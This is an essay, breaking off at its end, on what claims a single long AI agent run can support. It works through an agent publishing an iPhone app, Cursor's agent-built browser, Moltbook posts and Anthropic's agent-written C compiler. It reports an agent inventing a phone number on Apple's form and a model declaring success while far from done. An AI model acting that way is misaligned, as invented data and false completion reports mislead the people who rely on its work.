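# What a Single Open-Ended AI Agent Run Can and Cannot Establish

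## What an open-ended agent run is, and the kinds of claim made from one

In an open-ended agent run, an AI system works for hours, days or weeks toward a loosely specified goal, in a real or realistic setting, and nobody fixes the path or the full standard of success beforehand. In February 2025, Anthropic livestreamed one of its Claude models playing the video game Pokémon Red. Over the following year, Anthropic and others had AI systems manage a small office shop, write a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) and build a web browser from scratch. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes ten such projects from between February 2025 and March 2026, with reported costs from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars.

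These projects are interesting largely because they resemble real work much more than a standard test does. They are also hard to use as evidence, because there is typically no second run to compare with the first.

### Agents, configurations and runs

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that pursues goals in a complex environment by making plans and acting on them, with little human input. Most current agents consist of a language model and a scaffold. The model produces text, including requests to use tools such as a web browser or a command line. The scaffold is the software that carries out those requests, returns the results to the model, stores notes that serve as memory, and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model ends the work or the run reaches a limit on steps, time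 or money.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the same model, Devstral-2, on the same 500 programming tasks in two different scaffolds. It solved about 64% of the tasks in one scaffold and about 35% in the other. For this reason, they use "agent" to mean a model together with its scaffold, never a model alone.

A configuration is everything that affects the result: the model, scaffold, prompts, tools, budget, environment and people involved. A run is one continuous execution of one configuration on one goal, from start to stop. Benchmark papers often use "run" more broadly. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the word, a whole table of scores can be a single run if each task got one attempt under one set of conditions. The log, or trajectory, records everything that passed between the model, tools and environment during the run.

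### Why the same configuration takes different paths

Two runs of the same configuration will usually differ. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally with some randomness, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An early difference in wording can therefore lead to a different plan an hour later.

Bjarnason and his coauthors measured how much this matters using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent repairs reported faults in real software and automated tests check the repairs. They ran every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two randomness settings ten times over the 500 tasks, which gave 60,000 trajectories. Trajectories for the same task often split within the first few percent of their tokens. This happened even with randomness set to zero, because rounding, parallel computation and the way servers batch requests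 still introduce small differences. The share of tasks an agent solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between passes through the benchmark, depending on the combination.

That range understates the variation on any one task, because good luck on some of the 500 tasks offsets bad luck on others. One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time. So on more than a third of the tasks, the five attempts included both successes and failures, and someone who watched only one attempt could have seen either.

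Longer tasks leave more room for this. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents do office work across several business applications, resets the software to the same initial state before every attempt. Even so, for the four models tested this way, counting the best of three attempts instead of a single one raised the average score by roughly 8 percentage points. In the paper's example, an agent that passes each of a task's 12 checkpoints with probability 0.95, independently of the others, passes all 12 in only about 54% of runs (0.95<sup>12</sup>).

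When the goal is loose, what the agent attempts can also vary. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world in which agents pick their own goals after a short introduction, an agent that puts its effort into a 37-piece shelter may have less of its seven hours left for exploring dungeons. Its dungeon score would then reflect that choice as well as its ability. A run is thus one draw from the distribution of runs that the same configuration could have produced. A ten-day run differs from a software repair in too many ways for the numbers above to carry over directly, but there is little reason to expect the spread to be smaller across ten-day runs.

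### Open-world evaluations, and why they usually happen once

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" for a study that tests an AI system through runs of this kind. They classify evaluations along five dimensions:

1. **Openness.** The agent works in a deployment setting with live users, services or platforms, as opposed to a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment).
2. **Complexity and duration.** The task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
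3. **Number of tasks.** There is one task, or few enough that people can inspect each closely.
4. **Human intervention.** People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
5. **Method of evaluation.** The evaluators mainly read the logs in depth, where a benchmark would report an average score.

No single dimension decides whether a run counts as this kind of evaluation. The Pokémon stream and the compiler project both ran in sandboxes, but Kapoor and colleagues still count them because each was one long task that people assessed by examining it closely. They do not count every impressive use of an agent. Anthropic used agents to look for security flaws in Firefox mainly to get them fixed, and Kapoor and colleagues would treat such work as an evaluation only where somebody has documented the agent's part in it systematically and in public.

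The most obvious reason to stop at one run is cost. The compiler cost about $20,000 and took two weeks. AI Village, a project in which several agents share a group chat and pursue goals such as raising money for charity, costs about $50,000 a year. Reviewing a run also takes a lot of work, because the log of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens and judging an open-ended product often takes an expert. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators already struggle to inspect the volume of records that agents generate.

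Contact with the real world makes a run harder to repeat in ways that a larger budget would not fix. Each repetition takes up the time of outsiders who never agreed to take part, such as customers or reviewers, and the world changes between runs. A year later, an agent can find more information on the internet, possibly including an account of the earlier run.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that one run can be enough when the goal is to learn the best an agent can do with ample resources and help with incidental obstacles. Trying to bring out that best performance is called elicitation. Large samples, they point out, serve to measure average performance instead. They acknowledge that if the chance of success is low, one success may show that a task is feasible but tell a reader little about a typical attempt.

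### An agent publishes an iPhone app

The same group started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project to run evaluations of this kind regularly. For the first one, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. Many tests of coding already existed, so the researchers wanted to see whether an agent could handle the publishing process, which involves signing certificates, screenshots and descriptions, a privacy policy at a public web address, compliance questionnaires, and a review by Apple that can take days and end in rejection.

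The model was Claude Opus 4.6 and the scaffold was OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program that can operate a browser and work on a task for a long time. The agent had its own virtual Mac, with permission to control nearly everything on it, and accounts with GitHub, Gmail and Apple's developer program. The team mostly left OpenClaw at its default settings, but one change turned out to matter. A helper agent woke the main agent every 5 minutes, instead of the default 30, to check for news from Apple.

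The run succeeded if the app appeared in the App Store. The researchers also counted how often a person had to step in, and separated unavoidable cases from those that reflected a limitation of the agent. The agent could ask for help whenever it thought it needed to, and the team checked on it once a day. The researchers told it that this was an evaluation, that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and that it could freely hand over certain tasks, such as CAPTCHAs.

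The team did two dry runs before the main run, found several faults in the setup, and fixed them. The dry runs stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers with test apps. Preparing the environment took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model usage fees.

In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes and $25 to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Approval took ten days, and the whole run cost about $991, nearly all of it for checking whether Apple had answered. Partway through the wait, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to subagents (helper copies with less text to read each time) and began to keep shorter memory files. The running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

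People intervened five times. The researchers attribute one intervention to the agent, which asked for help because it could not find the Apple developer account login details the team had given it earlier. A team member suggested reusing those details and offered to handle the two-factor prompt. The agent searched its memory but did not try to log in. It then found a stored access key in its proper location, which was enough to resume checking.

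A footnote to the essay version of *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, lists the other four interventions. A person had to click through sensitive dialogs such as two-factor approval, because Apple deliberately stops software from doing so. A person also had to log in to the developer account, restart OpenClaw after it crashed, and approve the final release, a step the team had arranged in order to comply with Apple's rules.

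The debatable item is the crash. Kapoor and colleagues attribute it to infrastructure, but they acknowledge that this is a judgment call. OpenClaw was part of the configuration, however, so a claim about the configuration has to include the crash, while a claim about Claude Opus 4.6 alone can leave it out.

Nobody noticed another error during the run, so nobody intervened. Apple's review form asked for a phone number, and the agent made up a plausible one, of the kind reserved for fiction, although it could have asked the team. The researchers suspect that their own framing of the evaluation encouraged this. They found the number later in the logs. Apple still approved the app, which also had a sound switch that does nothing and a store screenshot with visible formatting errors. Because Apple's reviewers raised no objections, the run contains no example of the agent responding to a rejection.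 The researchers told Apple's security team about the result four weeks before publishing it, because they were concerned that spammers could do the same thing at scale. They also released the logs.

### Six kinds of sentence about one run

Different claims about those ten days need different kinds of evidence. The table sorts the claims into six kinds. The examples show the form each kind takes, and some may well be false.

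| Kind of claim | Example about the app run | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It happened | "An agent published a breathing-exercise app in the App Store, and people intervened five times." | Logs, the store listing, and a record of who did what |
| It can happen (existence claim) | "An AI agent can take a simple app from nothing to publication with little human help." | One genuine instance, with the help and the other conditions stated |
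| It always or never happens (universal claim) | "An agent that is able to ask for missing information never invents it." | To refute it, one genuine counterexample; to prove it, a reason that covers every case |
| This is why it happened here (causal claim) | "The agent invented the number because requests for help counted against it." | Traces in the run that fit this explanation and not its rivals, or an experiment that varies the suspected cause |
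| This is how often, or how typically, it happens (frequency or typicality claim) | "This configuration usually needs one avoidable intervention per app." | Repeated runs of a stated configuration, with every run counted |
| This is how things are changing (trend claim) | "Agents need less help to publish an app than they did a year ago." | Comparable runs from different dates, with the same task, rules and budget |

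Kirgis and colleagues draw a similar distinction for people who search large collections of logs. Someone looking for safety incidents, such as a coding agent deleting a database, may need only a few confirmed cases and should worry mostly about missing some. An analyst who wants to relate a behavior to success or failure needs a reliable way to label that behavior. Kirgis and colleagues ask for an experiment, or something close to one, to support claims about cause.

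Everyday wording hides these differences. Saying that an agent can do something is an existence claim, but saying that it cannot is a universal claim, since it denies that any run would ever succeed. Sentences without a number or quantifier are even less clear. "AI agents make up contact details" might mean that one agent did so once, that most do, or that agents have a standing tendency to do so. This tendency is called propensity, meaning how strongly a configuration leans toward a behavior, as distinct from whether it can show it.

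Typicality and frequency are in the same row because both refer to a whole set of runs, but they differ. A configuration might publish its app nine times out of ten, and one of those nine successes could still be atypical. Much of this run's $991 cost depended on how long Apple took to approve the app. If approval had come after two days, the same work by the agent would have cost far less.

The researchers' own account contains most of the six kinds, often close together. They report what happened when they say the agent had help with one avoidable problem. The essay's statement that "agents can autonomously submit apps that are eventually approved by Apple" is an existence claim, though "autonomously" is generous after five interventions. The researchers make a causal claim when they attribute the lost login details to poor memory management rather than an inability to log in. Their warning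 that app stores may soon face thousands of such submissions is a claim about a trend. The paper's remark about "an agent that sometimes requests help and sometimes silently invents data" reads like a description of a habit, but the run included only a few requests and one invention.

A claim about "the agent" can also become broader without anyone noticing, because the phrase may refer to the agent in this run, to Claude Opus 4.6 inside OpenClaw with this team on call, to Claude Opus 4.6 in any scaffold, or to AI agents in general. The app run's design mixes choices that suit different claims. The researchers kept OpenClaw close to its defaults so that the results would resemble what an ordinary user could expect, which suits a claim about typical behavior. But they also rehearsed twice, spent freely and removed obstacles by hand, which suits a claim about the best the agent could do.

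## Checking that the run happened as described

Claims about possibility, cause, frequency and trend all assume that the run took place as reported and that the agent did what the report credits to it. This assumption can be wrong in two ways. The event itself, such as the creation of a program that runs, may never have occurred. Or it may have occurred, but the description of it, such as "an agent built a browser from scratch", may claim too much.

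Both problems came up with the web browser that Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, announced on 14 January 2026. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin, the Cursor engineer behind the project, described setting hundreds of agents to work on "building a web browser from scratch" and wrote that they ran for close to a week and produced over a million lines of code. He linked to the code and included a video, but gave no build instructions and did not say which version worked. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, posted that the browser "kind of works". Headline writers were less careful. Fortune's headline for Goldman's (2026) *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* added "with no human help", and the news site The Decoder said the swarm "delivers a working browser".

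### 1. Compare the report with the state of the world

An agent's statement that it has finished is weak evidence, because agents sometimes report unfinished work as done. Lin recalls in *Towards self-driving codebases* that, in an early attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 often stopped and declared success when it was far from succeeding.

Settling the matter requires someone other than the agent, preferably outside the developer's team, to examine the product. For software, this person needs build instructions and the exact commit (a saved version of the code with its own identifier) that the claim refers to. Without such an examination, the record shows only that the developer or the agent reported a result.

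Two days after Cursor's announcement, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes tried to compile the browser's source code into a runnable program and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) also reported that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly and that recent changes had been added while the project's automatic checks were failing.

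embedding-shapes concluded that the browser had seemingly never compiled, which goes further than the test. The project had nearly 30,000 commits, and Lin puts the peak rate at about 1,000 an hour, so 100 commits could represent as little as six minutes of work. He also describes hundreds of agents compiling at the same time, which contradicts the suggestion that they never tried. By his account, the team tolerated small errors on purpose, because the work ground to a halt when every commit had to be perfect.

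Lin, who posts on the programmers' forum Hacker News as wilsonzlin, then wrote that he had merged a newer snapshot that fixed the build. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison followed the new build instructions on his own computer and got a working window. His blog entry *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), which has the same title as Lin's post, describes a Google homepage with badly styled buttons and a huge stray plus icon, and a mostly correct rendering of his own site. The public code failed to compile on 16 January, but a version published within the next three days compiled and displayed real pages. Neither test shows which version appears in Lin's video.

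### 2. List what people contributed

People can contribute before, during and after a run. The best evidence of their contributions is a dated list of interventions, together with the full instructions and logs. Such a record is how readers can know about the five interventions in the iPhone app run. Kapoor and colleagues warn that, without one, headline results can overstate an agent's autonomy.

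For the browser, the claim of no human help refers to the time between start and stop. Lin writes that the system needed no intervention once it had started. In an interview summarized in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), he went further and said that nobody could steer a run in progress, only stop it. This is plausible, but the account comes only from Cursor.

People did a lot of work before the run. Lin had worked on the browser since November, first as a side project, and tried several ways of organizing the agents. He put the official web standards into the project for the agents to consult. He also changed the instructions between runs when the results disappointed him. For instance, the first version's architecture could not grow into a full browser, and Lin blames his own specification. He writes that "taste, judgement, and direction came from humans".

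The repair after the announcement is the least documented part. In the thread under a reply by wilsonzlin, a commenter asked whether an agent had fixed the build by itself, an agent had fixed it on request, or a person had fixed it. Lin did not answer there. Others looked for clues in the commit history, where one commit appeared to involve Cursor's own agent. embedding-shapes pointed out that the username "Ubuntu", a default for people who log in to Amazon's servers by hand, appeared only twice, while "root" appeared more than 3,700 times. But usernames are weak evidence of who made a change, because a person and a program can share one. Willison's successful build is good evidence that the repaired browser could be built, but it does not show that the agents got it to that state without human help.

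### 3. Establish which model and scaffold acted

Logs that record the model behind each call, along with the scaffold version, would show which agent was used. Outsiders seldom get these records, so they usually have to rely on the developer's account. That may be enough to support the claim that some AI system did the work, but it is weak evidence for crediting a particular model.

Goldman reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 powered the browser project, and quotes an OpenAI engineer who credits the company's progress with its models. Both companies benefit from that account, though nobody seems to have disputed it. Lin, however, posted that the project began with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and that by the time of the announcement Cursor was choosing a different model for each role. In the wilsonzlin thread, embedding-shapes also noticed a commit by Jules, a coding agent from Google.

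Lin's descriptions of the scaffold do not quite match either. In the announcement, a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the work should continue. In the later post, Lin says that the team removed the judge while developing the system and that the final design has only planners and workers. A reader cannot tell from these two posts whether the week-long effort had a judge.

This probably wasn't a single run, either. Lin told Willison that about 2,000 agents worked at the peak, roughly 300 per machine, and that the team had split the browser into several work streams with separate instructions. That sounds more like several parallel runs sharing a codebase. Cursor logged every agent message and command with a timestamp, so it could probably clear up these points by publishing the logs.

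### 4. Ask whether the agent found, remembered or produced the result

An agent can produce a correct result by working it out, finding it online, or drawing on something the model learned in training. Someone who just needs a working program may not care which, but the difference matters when the claim is that the agent could do the same with a problem nobody has solved. Kapoor and colleagues note that internet access makes it hard to tell whether an agent is skilled at a class of tasks or looked up the answer to one of them.

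A complete log of pages opened and files downloaded shows whether the agent looked up a solution during the run. It doesn't show whether the agent recalled one from memory, so evaluators have to compare the product with public code or choose a task that has no public solution. Without these checks, a reader can say that the agent produced the result but not that it worked out the solution itself.

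This check is harder for browsers because several have public source code that an agent could draw on. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) quotes a blogger, Stefan Todoran, who concluded from the agents' planning documents that they had used two existing browsers, Servo and Chromium, as guides. Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer, read the code and judged that the agents had not copied it from existing browsers. He called it "a uniquely bad design". Both conclusions can be right, because an agent can take its plan from Servo and still write different code.

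Cursor's next large experiment blocked more of these routes. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes swarms that rebuilt the database program SQLite in the programming language Rust, working only from its documentation. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, Cursor withheld the source code, the tests, the finished program and internet access, and scored the results on a test suite that the agents did not know about. If these restrictions held, the agents could not have looked up a solution, but they could still have drawn on memory of SQLite's source code, which has been public for years and was very likely in the models' training data.

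### 5. Check each word against the artifact

The last check is whether the claim's wording fits what the agents made. The phrase "from scratch" caused the most trouble for Cursor. nindalf, a commenter on Hacker News, quoted a post in which Truell called the rendering engine "from-scratch in Rust" and listed its parts. nindalf compared that post with the project's list of dependencies (existing software that a program relies on). The table compares Truell's list with what commenters found in the code and what Lin said about it on Hacker News and to Willison.

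| Part in Truell's list | What it relied on |
|---|---|
| HTML parsing | html5ever, a component of Servo, for splitting a page's source into its elements |
| CSS cascade (deciding which style rules apply) | Servo components for reading styles and matching them to elements; Lin says agents developed the cascade itself |
| Layout | Taffy, an existing library that the agents modified, for two modern layout methods; agents wrote the others |
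| Text shaping | HarfBuzz, an existing library that major browsers also use |
| Paint | Skia, an existing graphics library, with a paint system that Lin says agents developed |
| Custom JavaScript engine | A copy of Lin's own earlier JavaScript parser project, which agents developed further; an agent had switched JavaScript off by the time of the interview |

nindalf concluded that the browser was just Servo "with extra steps". That is too strong, since the agents wrote much of the layout code and other substantial parts. "From scratch" is too strong in the other direction. Lin conceded that the agents should perhaps have written some of the borrowed parts themselves, and said he had never told them which libraries to avoid. He proposed a looser standard, under which a project may use any dependency that other major browsers use. A stricter standard was within reach: Willison (2026), in *One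 Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, describes how embedding-shapes and a single agent produced a much smaller browser in three days, in 20,000 lines of Rust, without any outside Rust libraries. Even that one used the operating system's own software to draw text and images.

The browser's reported size also needs checking. Truell wrote of more than 3 million lines, while Lin's announcement put the figure at over 1 million. Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, counts 3.16 million lines of Rust in the project, but this includes third-party code, test material and the agents' scratch files, so only part of the total is the agents' work on the browser.

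Whether the browser was "built" depends on what a reader expects from a browser. Willison's test supports the claim if a browser is a program that opens and shows legible pages, but not if it is a product that people could maintain and rely on. Software Improvement Group, which sells code analysis, gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems it sees, though that score measures how hard the code is to change, not whether the browser works. By July, Lin himself wrote that the project had succeeded as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software". Kapoor and colleagues cite the browser and Anthropic's C compiler as cases where confusion arose because the developers had not made clear what they were measuring.

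### Moltbook and the question of who wrote the posts

Moltbook is a social site whose members are supposed to be AI agents. Anyone can see that the posts exist, so the dispute there is about attribution, meaning whether the agent produced the content it gets credit for. The same post could come about in quite different ways:

- An agent with a general instruction to take part picks the subject and writes the post.
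- The agent's owner tells it what to post about, and the agent finds the words.
- The owner writes the text and publishes it through the agent's account.

Only the first of these is evidence of what agents do when people leave them alone. In the second, the agent wrote the post but a person supplied the idea, which matters a great deal if the idea made the post popular.

An account name alone is weak evidence of who wrote a post on Moltbook. According to slides on AI coding from Essence of Software, the site did not authenticate agents, so nothing confirmed that an agent was behind an account. The slides also report that a security failure in February 2026 exposed 1.5 million API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves. If these included the keys to agents' accounts, an outsider could have posted under an agent's name.

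The slides also describe the accounts as "mostly humans with huge fleets of bots". If one person runs a thousand accounts, the same idea may appear in all of them because of one prompt, so the repetition is poor evidence that a thousand agents reached the idea independently. The description doesn't show what share of the most popular posts people wrote or prompted, because a person who owns many bots may still let them write freely.

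That share has to come from checking individual posts. For each one, the strongest evidence would be the agent's full log, including its owner's messages, together with the site's record of how the post arrived. Posting times are weaker evidence. Some agents wake on a fixed schedule, as OpenClaw does by default, so a post far off that schedule suggests that a person stepped in. A post that arrives on schedule is little evidence that the agent acted on its own, since the owner could have dictated its subject in advance.

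### Restating the headline

A reader can turn the results of these checks into one sentence of the following form:

> Over [period], [model and scaffold], after [what people contributed], produced [the artifact, in the state somebody checked], according to [who checked it].

A report should name the source of any claim that rests on one party's word and omit claims that have no support. If a strong term fails a check, the report should replace it with the plain fact, for example by mentioning the libraries the agent used instead of saying it built the program "from scratch."

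The claim "AI agents built a web browser from scratch in a week with no human help" then becomes "By Cursor's account, groups of agents running mainly on OpenAI models, with instructions that an engineer had revised over earlier runs, wrote most of a browser in about a week. The browser relied on existing libraries for several core parts. Its public code did not compile when an outsider tried it, but a repaired version published within days displayed real pages with visible faults."

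The evidence behind a headline such as "AI agents start their own conversations on a social network without humans" supports only a much narrower claim: "In early 2026, accounts presented as AI agents published posts on Moltbook, a site that did not verify that agents were behind them, and people ran large numbers of these accounts." If an owner releases the log behind a post, a reader can make a stronger claim about that post.

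## Showing that something is possible

A report that passes the checks above supports the claim that a particular configuration did a particular thing on one occasion, with a particular amount of help. Most readers want a broader claim, that AI agents can do this sort of thing. A single instance is logically enough to support that claim, but it doesn't settle how much the word "can" covers.

### One instance proves one claim and refutes another

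The philosopher Karl Popper classified statements by whether observations can prove or refute them. "All ravens are black" is a universal statement. No number of black ravens proves it, because it also covers ravens that have not hatched yet, but one raven of another color refutes it. "There is a raven that is not black" is an existential statement. Finding one proves it, but no search can refute it, because there may always be one where nobody has looked.

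Each statement is the negation of the other, so a single bird proves one and refutes the other. The same is true of runs. If P(r) stands for "run r ended with a published app", then "some run did" (∃r P(r)) is the negation of "no run ever does" (∀r ¬P(r)). The iPhone app run proved that an agent can take a simple app through Apple's process with a little help, which refuted the opinion that no agent could.

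An existential statement without conditions is nearly useless, though. Popper rejected the idea that a statement is meaningful only if people could verify it, partly because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, "unicorns exist" would then count as scientific, although nothing could ever show it to be false. Nothing could show "With enough money, some agent could run a hospital" to be false either. Stating the conditions lets people look for errors, as they can in the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, with five human interventions and about $1,000, published an app within ten days.

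Universal claims have a matching weakness because their defenders can keep narrowing them. The invented phone number in the app run refutes the claim that an agent able to ask for missing information never invents it. A defender might reply that such an agent invents information only when its instructions penalize asking for help. That revision is fair because someone can test it by giving the same task without the penalty. But if the defender replied that a *well-made* agent never invents information, and then called any agent that did so badly made, no run could count against the claim.

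### Whether a run that nobody can repeat counts

Popper added a condition that seems to cause trouble for open-ended runs. He thought scientists should treat a theory as refuted only when they have found a reproducible effect, not just a few stray observations. Somebody must have described the effect in a modest hypothesis of its own, and that hypothesis must have survived testing. He thought events that nobody can reproduce had no significance for science because other people cannot check them.

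By Popper's standard, a ten-day run can refute a general claim even though no one can replay it step by step, as long as others can repeat the check of its result. He thought it would be enough to refute "all ravens are black" to establish that a family of white ravens lives in the New York zoo. Anyone who doubts that they are there can go and look, so nobody has to breed a second family.

The C compiler that Claude agents wrote at Anthropic is one example. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) made the source code public in February, so anyone can try the compiler on their own programs. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, whose work includes the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Outsiders can check that the compiler works more easily than they can check that agents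 wrote it. The project's history shows agents reserving tasks and adding code, but the work took place inside Anthropic, and outsiders cannot watch it again.

Logs help with this second kind of claim. Kapoor and colleagues concede that publishing logs does not make a run reproducible, but it lets other researchers check the experimenters' conclusions. Researchers can also repeat the attempt under a similar configuration, but only while the model is available. This is one reason to use open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep.

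The condition therefore bears on when to accept that an instance was genuine. Once people accept it, one is enough.

Doctors face a similar question about side effects. If a patient falls ill after taking a drug, the illness might have come anyway, so a single report usually counts as weak evidence. One traditional remedy is to stop the drug, see whether the symptoms fade, and give it again. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that some single reports settle the matter without this. They list four kinds:

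- Tests show that the drug, or something the body turned it into, makes up the diseased tissue or deposit.
- The place or pattern of the injury points to the drug, as when aspirin applied in the mouth causes ulcers there.
- A test on the patient reproduces the damage, as when a skin patch with the drug on it reacts to light and patches without the drug do not.
- The patient has an infection with the same organism that was in the product.

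Each of these lets the doctor link the drug to the harm without seeing the harm twice. A good log can similarly link an agent to an outcome. If the log contains the command that submitted an app, and Apple's records show a submission from that account at the same minute, the agent very likely submitted it.

Aronson and Hauben also warn about innocent bystanders. A urinary stone made mostly of the drug triamterene is definitive evidence that the drug caused it, but a stone containing only a little may have formed for other reasons and picked up the drug afterwards. Similarly, an agent's name on a few commits in a large project shows that the agent took part, but somebody else may have done the work that matters. Aronson and Hauben add that even a definitive report doesn't establish the size of the risk, which has to be measured in other studies.

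### A surprising run refutes a bundle of assumptions

Some reactions to injections may come from latex in the container's stopper, not from the drug. Aronson and Hauben suggest that in such cases doctors could attribute the harm to the whole formulation. This is a small instance of a problem that philosophers name after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. He argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis by itself, because predicting the result of an experiment also requires assuming that the instruments work, that the samples are pure, and much else. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the physicist can't tell which from the experiment.

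Suppose someone believed in January 2026 that no AI agents could write a compiler able to build Linux, the operating system kernel. To get from that belief to the prediction that Carlini would fail, they would need further assumptions:

- No person writes the hard parts.
- The tests can tell a working compiler from a broken one.
- The agents' compiler does all the compiling when it builds Linux.
- The agents do not reproduce an existing compiler from memory.

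The run succeeded, so something in the bundle was false. For ordinary computers with x86 processors, one assumption is known to be false, namely that the agents' compiler can build a bootable Linux without help. The early stage of starting Linux on these machines needs very compact 16-bit code. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes where the limit is 32, so it hands this part to GCC, the standard free compiler. The run therefore does not refute the claim that agents could not write a compiler that builds a bootable x86 Linux without help from another compiler.

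Duhem thought that logic alone cannot identify which assumption is false, so scientists have to rely on good sense. For agent runs, that mostly means testing the assumptions separately. Carlini writes that the compiler does not need GCC for this step on ARM and RISC-V, two other processor families, so anyone who suspects that the result depended on GCC can test the compiler on one of those. The fourth assumption is harder to test. The agents had no internet access, but, as in Cursor's SQLite experiment, they could still have relied on memory of public source code.

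### What the C compiler refuted and what it left open

Carlini, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, designed the project to find out what language models can just barely achieve. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel with no agent in charge. Each ran in its own isolated container, and all of them shared one copy of the code. An agent reserved a task by writing a file to a shared folder, did the work, merged its changes with the other agents', and released the task. A loop then started a new session. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust.

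The compiler can build a version of Linux that boots on three kinds of processor. It also compiles several large programs, including the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a working compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not build any large real-world project.

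These results refute some general claims and leave others exactly where they were.

| Claim somebody might have held | After the run |
|---|---|
| Agents cannot write a compiler that handles large real programs. | Refuted, since it compiles SQLite, PostgreSQL, FFmpeg and others |
| Many agents cannot share one codebase without a coordinator. | Refuted for this project, where task files and tests kept them apart |
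| Agents cannot write a compiler fit for production use. | Open. The output runs less efficiently than GCC's does with every optimization switched off, and some projects fail to compile |
| Agents cannot replace the whole set of tools around a compiler. | Open. The assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still buggy, and the demonstration video used GCC's |
| Agents cannot do this without an expert who builds the tests. | Open. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the environment |
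| One agent cannot keep a two-week project in its head. | Open. Each session started with no memory of the others and relied on notes and tests |

People argued most about the row on production quality. Kapoor and colleagues describe enthusiasts who saw months of expert work done in days and critics who saw something well short of what a competent compiler engineer would produce. The enthusiasts were comparing the program with what agents could do before, while the critics were comparing the same program with what professionals sell. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the project is strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on well-specified tasks, and weaker evidence that the results meet production standards. That seems right, and it is consistent with Carlini's own list of faults.

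### How the conditions fix the meaning of "can"

The claim "Claude can write a C compiler" leaves out nearly everything that made the result possible. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session, so it was done in many small pieces. That suited this task unusually well because C compilers have large public test suites, so an agent could pick a failing test, change the code, and immediately see whether the test passed. Carlini says the checks have to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents solve the wrong problem.

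Carlini also helped during the project. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, all sixteen kept finding the same fault, fixing it, and overwriting one another's fixes. He wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler, so that each agent could look for faults in different files. Near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks that blocked such changes. He describes the agents as working "without active human intervention", which is fair if it means that nobody wrote the compiler's code or answered questions. But without these steps the agents would probably have stayed stuck, so a claim about what the agents can do has to include them.

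A claim stated in this way extends more safely to runs with more resources than to other cases. If a configuration completed a task with $20,000 and an expert's help, it can presumably complete it with $40,000 and the same help. The run does not establish whether the configuration can succeed with $2,000, with a beginner writing the tests, or on a different task, such as a program for which no test suite exists.

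The political scientist Joachim Blatter calls the remaining kind of generalization "possibilistic." Blatter (2012), *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously*, contrasts it with statistical generalization, which goes from the cases studied to a wider population of similar cases. Possibilistic generalization starts from the combination of conditions that produced an outcome and adds it to the set of combinations known to work. It can also map combinations that might work but that nobody has tried.

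Suppose that four conditions mattered to the compiler run: a model as strong as Opus 4.6, excellent tests, GCC to compare against, and several agents in parallel. If each can be present or absent, there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 combinations. The run showed that one of them, with all four present, can work. Carlini's attempts with earlier models are evidence about a second, in which only the model is weaker, although he does not say whether everything else stayed the same. The other fourteen might also work.

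Blatter cautions that a factor necessary in one case may be unnecessary in another, because different routes can lead to the same result. The agents needed a way past the kernel, and GCC provided it, but another team might find a different way.

Blatter's scheme does not transfer completely, however, because he wants conditions that are jointly sufficient, and in his definition a sufficient condition always brings about the outcome. With language models, the same sixteen agents and the same tests might fail the next time, so a single success establishes only that the combination can produce the result. One run can hardly show how often it would do so.

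### A study that set out to show existence

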